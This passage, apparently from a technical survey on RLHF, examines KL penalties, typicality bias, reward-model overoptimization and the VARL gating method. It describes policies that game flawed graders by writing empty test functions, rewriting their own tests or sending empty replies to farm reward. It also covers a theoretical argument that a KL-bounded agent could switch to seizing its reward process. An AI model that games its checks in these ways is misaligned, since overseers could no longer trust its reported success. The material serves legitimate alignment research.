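The bias protects against the exploit, which made up 97.8% of the output without the bias. But the common bug (B) now outscores the novel correct program (C). MARA, which gives rare good answers a bonus, would also fail here, because any threshold that excludes B now excludes C too. Methods that help rare good answers depend on a reward that scores those answers highly.

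### Familiar or just clearer?

This argument assumes that $\alpha$ measures raters' preference for familiar text. But two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and a base model usually assigns a higher probability to clear, consistent text than to muddled text. Raters who prefer the clearer response would then produce a positive $\alpha$ even if they had no bias toward familiar text.

HelpSteer gives good reason to take this seriously. Wang and colleagues define coherence as consistency and clarity of expression, and coherence ratings correlate with helpfulness ratings at 0.63. They also use a base model's perplexity to measure coherence automatically, reasoning that more predictable text is more coherent. Zhang and colleagues matched responses on correctness but not on coherence, although the dataset has ratings for both. Matching on both would be a much better test.

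Their checks on other data don't settle the question. They took 2,500 pairs from each of four more preference datasets and counted how often the preferred response was also the more probable one under five base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance would give 50%. Sampling error is about two percentage points, so the lowest rate is consistent with no effect. The pairs also weren't matched on correctness. In one of the four datasets, *HelpSteer2* (2024), correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94, so raters may have preferred the more probable responses largely because they were right. In another, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rather than people provided the labels.

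A cleaner experiment would vary how predictable a text is while holding its quality fixed. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to build such pairs with Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes improbable words more likely, produced less predictable stories, but one was incoherent, describing a river that had not existed for centuries and yet was missing from a map. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The two researchers read eight pairs drawn from both methods, without knowing which story was more predictable, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. Eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show how easily a preference for quality can look like a preference for typicality.

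Some typicality bias in human ratings is still likely, given the psychological research. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 are best read as the combined effect of familiarity and any aspects of quality that the correctness ratings miss.

### What reward models add

A reward model can also exaggerate weak patterns in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features common in AI-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to increase one feature at a time, then compared people's choices with those of reward models. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

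The training data is part of the cause. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from this that lists are good in themselves. Training on extra examples in which the exaggerated response loses reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% of cases to 32.5%.

Text with these features isn't necessarily more probable under a base model, since jargon can make text harder to predict. But the study shows that removing a bias from raters may not be enough to remove it from the reward.

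### Do AI judges prefer text they find probable?

Developers increasingly replace human raters with *AI judges*, language models that read two responses and choose the better one. Their choices can serve as training data, so a preference for predictable text would affect the reward just as a human rater's would.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. No judge scored its own responses. Each scored responses from a different-sized model in its own family or from models in the other families. To avoid mistaking good writing for favoritism, they compared different judges' support for the same family's responses. All four families' responses got more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

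Familiarity may explain much of this favoritism. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a same-family response as to a token from another family. Adjusting for this likelihood reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that the reduction doesn't establish a cause, because text that judges find more predictable may also be better. On the comparisons where two human annotators agreed, adjusting for the human verdict left the family effect almost unchanged. This makes quality a less likely explanation for the favoritism, but it doesn't isolate the effect of likelihood.

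Other studies find that likelihood only partly explains judges' preferences. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked judges to choose between answers in different languages. Preference correlated at about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, so judges tended to choose the more predictable answer. But one judge still tended to prefer English over Chinese when perplexity was equal. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how judges evaluate their own and other models' outputs at similar perplexity. Among the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark.

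Training can make a model's writing more predictable without strengthening its preference for predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their base versions through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. By an outside model's measure, the trained versions' stories were less surprising per token than the base versions', by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr.

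Yet when they asked each version which of two stories was better, the preference for the more predictable one grew by an estimated less than one percentage point. Ten writing prompts are too few to rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The comparisons also mixed stories from different training stages, so a preference for better-trained writers could hide a preference for predictability.

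Asking a judge to reward creativity instead may not help. When asked which text was "more creative", one version of the language model Zephyr chose a story with its words in random order over the original 87% of the time, but it chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was "better".

### Other causes of uniformity, and the opposite problem

Typicality bias in preference data also can't explain diversity lost before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at successive training stages. On a scale where 100% means maximum diversity, the base model scored 45.4%, falling to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore happened before preference training. The bias may have contributed to the later loss, but these figures don't support treating it as the main cause of the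 whole decline.

Nor does fine-tuning always make a model too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model's variety with that of the people it is supposed to imitate. Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If the people give answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the model gives it with probability $q(a)$, the *collision ratio* is

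$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}.$$

A value above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a value below 1 means it is too diverse, or *over-dispersed*. In the earlier example, where 70% of people prefer apples, a model that says apples 90% of the time has a ratio of 1.41, and one that chooses at random has a ratio of 0.86. The ratio measures only variety, so a model that chose apples only 30% of the time would still score a perfect 1.

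Skobelev and colleagues show that training on a limited sample can push the ratio either way. Write $b(a)$ for the average error in the model's probability for answer $a$, across many training runs. The expected ratio is then

$$E[R]=1+\frac{\text{variance between runs}+\sum_a b(a)^2+2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)}{\sum_a p(a)^2}.$$

The variance and the squared errors can only make the model more uniform. The last sum is negative when the model gives popular answers too little probability, and it can outweigh the others. This happened with small models trained from scratch on very little data from an artificial language, which spread their guesses too widely. With more data, the models became too uniform instead.

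Larger models were also too uniform in some cases and too varied in others. Before further fine-tuning, three of four instruction-trained models were too uniform on opinion surveys, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. When the four models wrote programs, both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers and both Gemma models were less varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four models closer to the human level on both tasks, but a small amount could move a model further from it. One Qwen model began near the human level on the surveys, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one of them before recovering.

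These results are consistent with the sharpening formula, which concerns reinforcement learning and compares a policy with its reference rather than with people. If the reference was more varied than people, a policy can be sharper than the reference and still more varied than people. The results do show that fine-tuning doesn't automatically reduce variety.

### Verbalized sampling

If training has suppressed the less typical answers without erasing them, a different prompt might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, which asks for several answers with a probability for each. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of a single joke. The most typical reply to this request is a varied list, so a preference for typical replies no longer forces the model toward one particular joke.

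The table shows average diversity scores across several models, with the same total number of answers for each method.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one answer at a time | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Ask for a list of five | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Ask for five with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

Much of the gain, especially for jokes, comes from simply asking for a list. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, likewise found that requesting all the answers in one prompt gave more variety than requesting one or two at a time. On the Tülu model after DPO, verbalized sampling recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for ordinary prompting. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so much of the variety must have survived training.

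Other tests suggest that models can describe a range of answers better than they can produce it. In *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated predictions of how people would respond were closer to the real distribution than ten repeated samples were in the vast majority of experiments. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also reports that stated distributions tend to be more accurate than simulated ones. But the models in these tests were predicting other people's answers, so the results show what a model knows about human variety rather than which of its own answers training has suppressed.

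The technique works better on more capable models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. When Nik Khah and Bahreini told the small Zephyr model to write a story that it would produce less than 10% of the time, the stories were, if anything, slightly more predictable. The researchers suggest that the model used melodramatic elements, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be just what a base model would predict.

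## The case that resemblance fails as a safeguard

A penalty for leaving familiar behavior keeps rare correct answers rare. Designers might accept this drawback if the penalty reliably stopped exploits, but a policy can sometimes collect nearly all the available proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays small. This can happen because the reference policy only approximates the people it imitates, or because a few errors in the proxy are so large that even a tiny chance of triggering them greatly raises the expected reward.

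### What a predictor can't rule out

The usual reference policy is a language model trained to predict what people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty for diverging from such a predictor protects much less than a penalty for diverging from the people themselves.

Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button. A model trained only on observations of the person can't rule out a press, so it assigns one a probability of 1%. It is still a good predictor, because the person's behavior has a KL divergence from the model of just $-\log 0.99$, or 0.01 nats. A policy that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. Training a predictor makes the person's divergence from the model small, but safety depends on the policy's divergence from the person,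 which can still be infinite.

The main theorem is about Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that might be producing the person's behavior. It gives each program an initial weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, with length in bits, so it favors simple explanations. It then shifts weight toward the programs that predict the data well.

Any program that predicts the person well can be modified to stop imitating and start maximizing the proxy reward when a certain event first happens. Until that event, the original and modified programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The modified program starts with less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions took 20 bits, the modified programs would have at least about a millionth as much weight as the originals. A policy that followed them would then diverge from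 the predictor by at most $\log 2^{20}$, or about 14 nats. The policy incurs this divergence once, when it switches, and can then maximize reward for as long as it runs.

According to the theorem, whenever something unprecedented happens, some policy earns nearly the highest possible proxy reward with a limited total KL divergence. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, not on how safely the person behaved or how long the policy runs afterward.

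More training data helps only by covering more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one is more complex, meaning it takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their example is self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

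The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy fits within the budget. To conclude that this is dangerous, we must also assume that near-maximal proxy reward requires bad behavior, such as seizing control of the reward process, and that the agent is capable enough to find that behavior.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

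A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune because the agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues instead built the agent so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because once a transcript consists of empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change in spacing, and the agent sent empty replies less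 consistently.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model would do only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent after a student writes something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent differed more from human teachers than from the model of them.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agents in 85% of pairs and to the 20-nat agents in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average KL per token was lower. A small divergence per token can therefore be misleading when a conversation is long.

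Defenders of KL penalties can reply that the theorem describes an idealized predictor nobody can build, and that an unresponsive teacher is no catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment also doesn't test one step of the argument. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing behavior being simple to describe because it maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward. But the experiment supports the claim that an agent can push a predictor into simple behavior that people would rarely show, while incurring little KL penalty.

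### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The theorem reveals a problem with the reference model more than with staying close to a reference. Cohen and colleagues argue for KL over *total variation distance*, which measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If designers limit that distance instead, only actions that maximize the proxy reward gain probability, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference.

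Their proposal keeps the KL limit and replaces the predictor with a pessimistic one. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages over all the explanations it considers, so an action keeps some probability if any of them allows it. The pessimistic version works differently:

1. Rank the possible models of the person by how probable they are, given the data.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of the models ranked at or above it.
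3. Give each action the *lowest* probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.

If three models remain and assign probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0 to an action, the pessimistic predictor assigns it 0. An agent with any finite KL budget then can't take that action. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

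The guarantee holds because the pessimistic predictor gives each action the minimum probability assigned by any remaining model. If a correct model of the person remains, that minimum never exceeds the person's own probability of taking the action. Dividing by a smaller number makes the KL divergence larger, so any policy within budget under the pessimistic predictor is also within budget under the person's true behavior. A small enough $\alpha$ makes it very likely that the correct model is never dropped.

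Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda showed earlier that the sum over all time of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so these requests become rare. But in an unfamiliar situation the remaining models might rule out every action, and then the agent can only ask.

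The list of models makes this hard to build, because computing the weights of all possible explanations is intractable and standard training produces a single network that predicts well on average. Developers could train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but the guarantee fails if all of them miss the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this shortcut where a catastrophe is possible, and they could not test their proposal. They also expect the proposal to limit how far a system could surpass human performance, since it forbids anything a demonstrator certainly wouldn't do.

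### Rare errors with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can fail even when the reference policy perfectly copies trusted behavior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can happen when the proxy reward contains rare but enormous errors.

Suppose that one useless response earns 10,000 by mistake, and the reference policy gives it once in 100 million attempts. A new policy gives it once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise copies the reference. This adds $0.001\times 10{,}000=10$ to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is

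$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{0.00000001}+0.999\log\frac{0.999}{0.99999999}\approx 0.0115-0.0010=0.0105\text{ nats}.$$

At $\beta=1$, the penalty subtracts 0.01 from a gain of 10. The gain would still exceed the penalty at any $\beta$ below about 950. Yet the new policy behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time, so its true reward has hardly changed, and someone reading its outputs would see the exploit about once in a thousand responses.

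Exploiting larger errors can require even less departure from the reference distribution. An error of size $x$ needs a probability of only about $10/x$ to add 10 to the average proxy reward. The departure required depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The table compares a heavy tail, where an error of size $x$ has reference probability $1/x^2$, with a light one, where it has probability $e^{-x}$. Every row adds about 10 to the average proxy reward.

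| Size of error | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, that policy's true reward is no better than the reference's. The result also applies to KL penalties on occupancy measures.

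With the light tail, the same gain always requires about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering the penalty weight raises the average true reward without limit.

Even light-tailed errors can make selection useless if they are not independent of true reward. Suppose that true reward follows a bell curve, and that the proxy measures it perfectly except for ordinary responses, where it adds a wide but light-tailed error that averages zero. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large positive errors, so selecting for those scores yields no more true reward on average than not selecting at all.

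To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and add only about 0.026 to the average reward. In the worked case, by contrast, 0.01 nats was enough for a gain of 10. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

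These measurements give defenders a good reply for the reward models tested. Defenders can also propose a simple fix: capping the reward. If no response can earn more than 1, giving an exploit once in 1,000 attempts adds at most 0.001 to the average reward. But a cap can distort the goal when the true reward has extreme values, as with the profits of a trading program. It also doesn't remove ordinary exploits. In the four-program example, the exploit earned only 2 and still made up 97.8% of the output at $\beta=0.1$.

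A developer who monitors rewards should also notice extreme ones immediately, because a policy normally has to produce the response with a reward of 10,000 during training before it can learn to use it. This reply is weaker if a future system can work out where the large errors are without trying them first.

Another option is to penalize increases in rare behavior more heavily. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could raise the exploit's probability only from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million, which adds 0.001 to the average reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the *Rényi divergence*, a generalization of KL. One version, the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, is 4.6 nats for the change that has a KL of 0.01. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the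 average reward for a broad class of heavy tails. These replies abandon KL but keep the idea that resemblance can be a safeguard.

### Does a penalty do more than stopping early?

Light tails alone don't explain why policies in ordinary RLHF exploit reward models that appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors aren't independent of the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this exploitation.

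Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, as the true, or "gold", reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

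In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-n and $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger proxy models and more data raised the gold score that optimization could reach.

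These curves support the idea that too much distance from the reference is harmful. Surprisingly, when Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, it raised the proxy score at any given divergence but not the gold score, so a developer watching the proxy would have been more misled. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also limited how much the policy could change at each step, which already slowed its movement away from the initial policy.

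*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) replies that stopping when the divergence reaches a threshold is an implicit form of KL regularization. On this view, Gao and colleagues compared two ways of staying close to the reference and found them about equally good. This is a fair defense of staying close, but it leaves little reason to prefer a penalty over a well-chosen stopping point. Finding that point also requires some measure of the true reward.

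Later results are mixed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a similar setup and made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. A KL penalty alone could stop the decline in the gold score only at a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. A weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without a notable loss of performance when they trained five reward models and either gave each response the lowest of the five scores or lowered its score when the models disagreed.

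A penalty can also fail to prevent the decline. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained on the scores of small AI judges that graded without reasoning first learned to get the highest marks from those judges, while a stronger judge scored them lower and lower. Adding a KL penalty didn't stop this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of decline when DPO or similar methods replace reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement learning curve above fits it well.

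The most favorable recent results for the penalty come from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which compares the penalty with *gradient regularization*. Gradient regularization penalizes steep slopes in the training objective, which steers training toward flatter regions without holding the policy near its starting point. The reasoning is that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in behavior loses most of the reward. The table shows win rates against reference answers for instruction following, and accuracy for school-level mathematics.

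| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

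With an AI judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a KL penalty, and adding the penalty prevented this. On the instruction task, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every method early, and training with the penalty still did better than training without it, which suggests a penalty can do more than early stopping. But where an answer key made the reward harder to exploit, the smaller model scored eight points lower with the penalty, and the larger one did not benefit.

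Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every row, so staying close to the reference model wasn't necessary for avoiding exploits in these tests. But Ackermann and colleagues note that gradient regularization may favor an exploit that sits on a broad, flat peak.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't fix the proxy. That description fits most of these results. The KL penalty helps most when the reward is easy to exploit, and improving the reward allows a lighter penalty.

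### No exploits, but little learning

A penalty might also stop an exploit by preventing the policy from learning much at all. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates this problem.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to solve medium and hard programming puzzles. The grader gave full marks if the program passed the real tests, but because of a flaw, it also gave full marks if the model wrote its own test function and that function ran without an error, so an empty test function earned as much as a correct solution. They counted a response as reward hacking if it used this trick and the solution was wrong.

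During training, the model's instructions described it as an expert programmer. Zhao and colleagues then tested it with those instructions and three alternatives, one of which told it not to hack the reward.

| Training method | Accuracy, training instructions | Average accuracy, all four | Hacking, training instructions | Hacking when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0% | 0% |
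| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 45.4% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| With ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| With KL penalty under default instructions | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Without a penalty, the model hacked the reward in about half of its responses, even when told not to. An ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 eliminated the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the original model's under all four sets of instructions. On average, the penalty preserved less than one point of a gain of about 4.5 points.

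The last row supports the defenders' best reply. Zhao and colleagues trained the model on the task under the programmer instructions, but applied a KL penalty of the same weight only to its behavior without special instructions. Hacking almost disappeared and the average gain in accuracy remained. So the loss of accuracy came from where they applied the ordinary penalty, and perhaps from its weight, rather than from KL penalties in general. When they tested the new method at several weights, even 0.01 nearly eliminated hacking, while heavier weights mainly reduced accuracy. A lighter ordinary penalty might also have kept more of the gain.

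The differences in accuracy are also uncertain. Under the training instructions, unpenalized training scored 4.7 points higher in accuracy than training with the ordinary penalty, but its results had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The difference in hacking, however, is far too large for chance to explain.

It is less clear why the ordinary penalty worked so well. On a puzzle the model can't solve, the trick earns 3 points more than an honest wrong answer. By the formula for the optimal policy, that difference multiplies the odds of the trick by $e^{60}$ at $\beta=0.05$, which would outweigh almost any initial rarity. The training algorithm rescales rewards, so the exact figure doesn't carry over, but the optimal policy would probably still hack. More likely, the penalty kept the model from discovering the trick during its 200 training updates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their own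 method works similarly, by giving reinforcement learning fewer chances to sample and reinforce the exploit. If that is right, a more capable model, or the same model trained for longer, could still find the trick under the same penalty.

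## Making resemblance secondary to correctness

In Zhao and colleagues' programming puzzles, an ordinary KL penalty stopped the model from cheating but also kept it from learning much. The penalty applied to every response, whether right or wrong. An alternative, called *gating*, is to check the answer first and count resemblance only if the answer passes, so a wrong answer gets no reward however ordinary it looks.

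Damani and colleagues built their discriminator reward this way. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), gives a response $y$ the reward

$$R(y)=v(y)\,D(\phi(y)).$$

Here $v(y)$ is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the response came from the demonstrations. The function $\phi$ determines the discriminator's input, which may be only part of the response or a summary of it.

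### Why multiply instead of add?

The two signals could also be added. The table compares the options using made-up discriminator scores for a policy that has started to overuse both an exploit and an unusual correct answer.

| Response | Verifier | Discriminator | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Unusual correct answer | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
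| Exploit | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Ordinary wrong answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

With the sum, an exploit earns twice as much as an honest wrong answer, even after the discriminator has learned to recognize the exploit. So a model that can't yet solve the problem has a strong incentive to cheat. With the product, cheating raises its reward by only 0.01. But the product also gives an unusual correct answer barely more reward than a wrong one, whereas the sum gives the correct answer at least 1 point.

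The gap between 0.01 and 0 stays small only if the training algorithm doesn't rescale it. GRPO, the algorithm used here, usually does. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward for that prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose a model gives seven wrong answers and one exploit. After the division, the exploit's advantage is 2.65 whether its reward was 1 or 0.01, so the discriminator's low score has no effect. Damani and colleagues leave out the division, so a reward of 0.01 gives the exploit an advantage of less than 0.01.

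The reward uses the discriminator's probability itself, which is never negative, because other common choices can penalize correct answers. With the log odds, $\log\bigl(D/(1-D)\bigr)$, a correct answer that looks unlike the demonstrations gets a negative reward, so the policy would do better to fail. The only policy outputs used to train the discriminator are those that pass the verifier, so it learns how correct answers differ from the demonstrations instead of learning to spot obvious mistakes.

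### Three experiments

Damani and colleagues compared VARL with training on the verifier alone and on the discriminator alone.

| Task | Before | VARL | Verifier alone | Discriminator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, accuracy | 50% | 65%, with small edits | similar accuracy, with large rewrites | small edits, no gain in accuracy |
| Stories, win rate against human stories | 2% | 22% | slightly higher, but less varied | little gain, but human-like |
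| Arithmetic with a flawed verifier, true accuracy | 20% | 60%, with about 1% hacking | almost all hacking | little hacking, little gain |

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model had to repair programs from coding competitions. The demonstrations were 22,000 human fixes, and the verifier was a set of unit tests. The instructions prohibited rewriting everything from scratch, but training on the tests alone taught the model to do it anyway. VARL reached similar accuracy while changing about as much of each program as people do.

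In the second, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote stories from prompts posted on Reddit. There is no objective check for a good story, so the "verifier" was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that compared each story with a human one. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, did the final judging. Stories from the model trained on the verifier alone won slightly more comparisons than VARL's, but more than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of tones and styles, but they won 22% of their comparisons, well short of the 50% that would mean parity with human stories.

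The third task tests resemblance as a safeguard. A 3-billion-parameter model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution and the tests in separate files. The proxy reward came from running the solution against the returned tests, so the model could pass by rewriting them. The true reward came from running the solution against the original tests. The demonstrations came from another AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained this kind of hack.

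VARL nearly matched a model trained on the true reward. Hacking rose briefly around the 30th training step and then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognize them as the policy's outputs. The ideal discriminator's formula, $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, predicts this.

The formula doesn't predict that hacking would fall as low as 1%. An ideal discriminator doesn't penalize hacks that are as common in the policy's passing answers as in the demonstrations, where the rate is 10%. And on a puzzle the model can't solve, a hack with any positive score still earns more reward than an honest failure, so the policy that maximizes VARL's reward would hack on those puzzles. The low measured rate probably reflects how training went, including how soon the discriminator learned to recognize the hacks, so a longer run or a more capable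 model might behave differently. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL won't always prevent hacking.

### Was the KL penalty given a fair chance?

For comparison, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then trained it on the flawed verifier with a KL penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. Hacking stayed above 96% at every penalty weight they tried.

They say this happened because a KL penalty works on individual tokens, and a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too light, with weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Suppose the fine-tuned model hacked only once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always hacks would then have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from that model. Even the heaviest weight would subtract only 0.07 from its reward, while each hack adds 1. Zhao and colleagues eliminated hacking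 on a different task with a penalty weight of 0.05. So the experiment shows that VARL beats a light KL penalty, but not how it compares with a heavier one.

The story task gives better evidence that the two kinds of resemblance differ. Raising the KL weight made the stories somewhat more human-like but limited the win rate, and even at the highest weight the stories were less human-like than VARL's.

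### What the discriminator sees

The results depend on the choice of $\phi$. For bug fixing, the discriminator received the fixed program but not the reasoning that led to it, so the model could reason in ways that people don't. For the arithmetic task, the discriminator received both returned files. If it had received only the solution file, it would have missed a rewritten test file.

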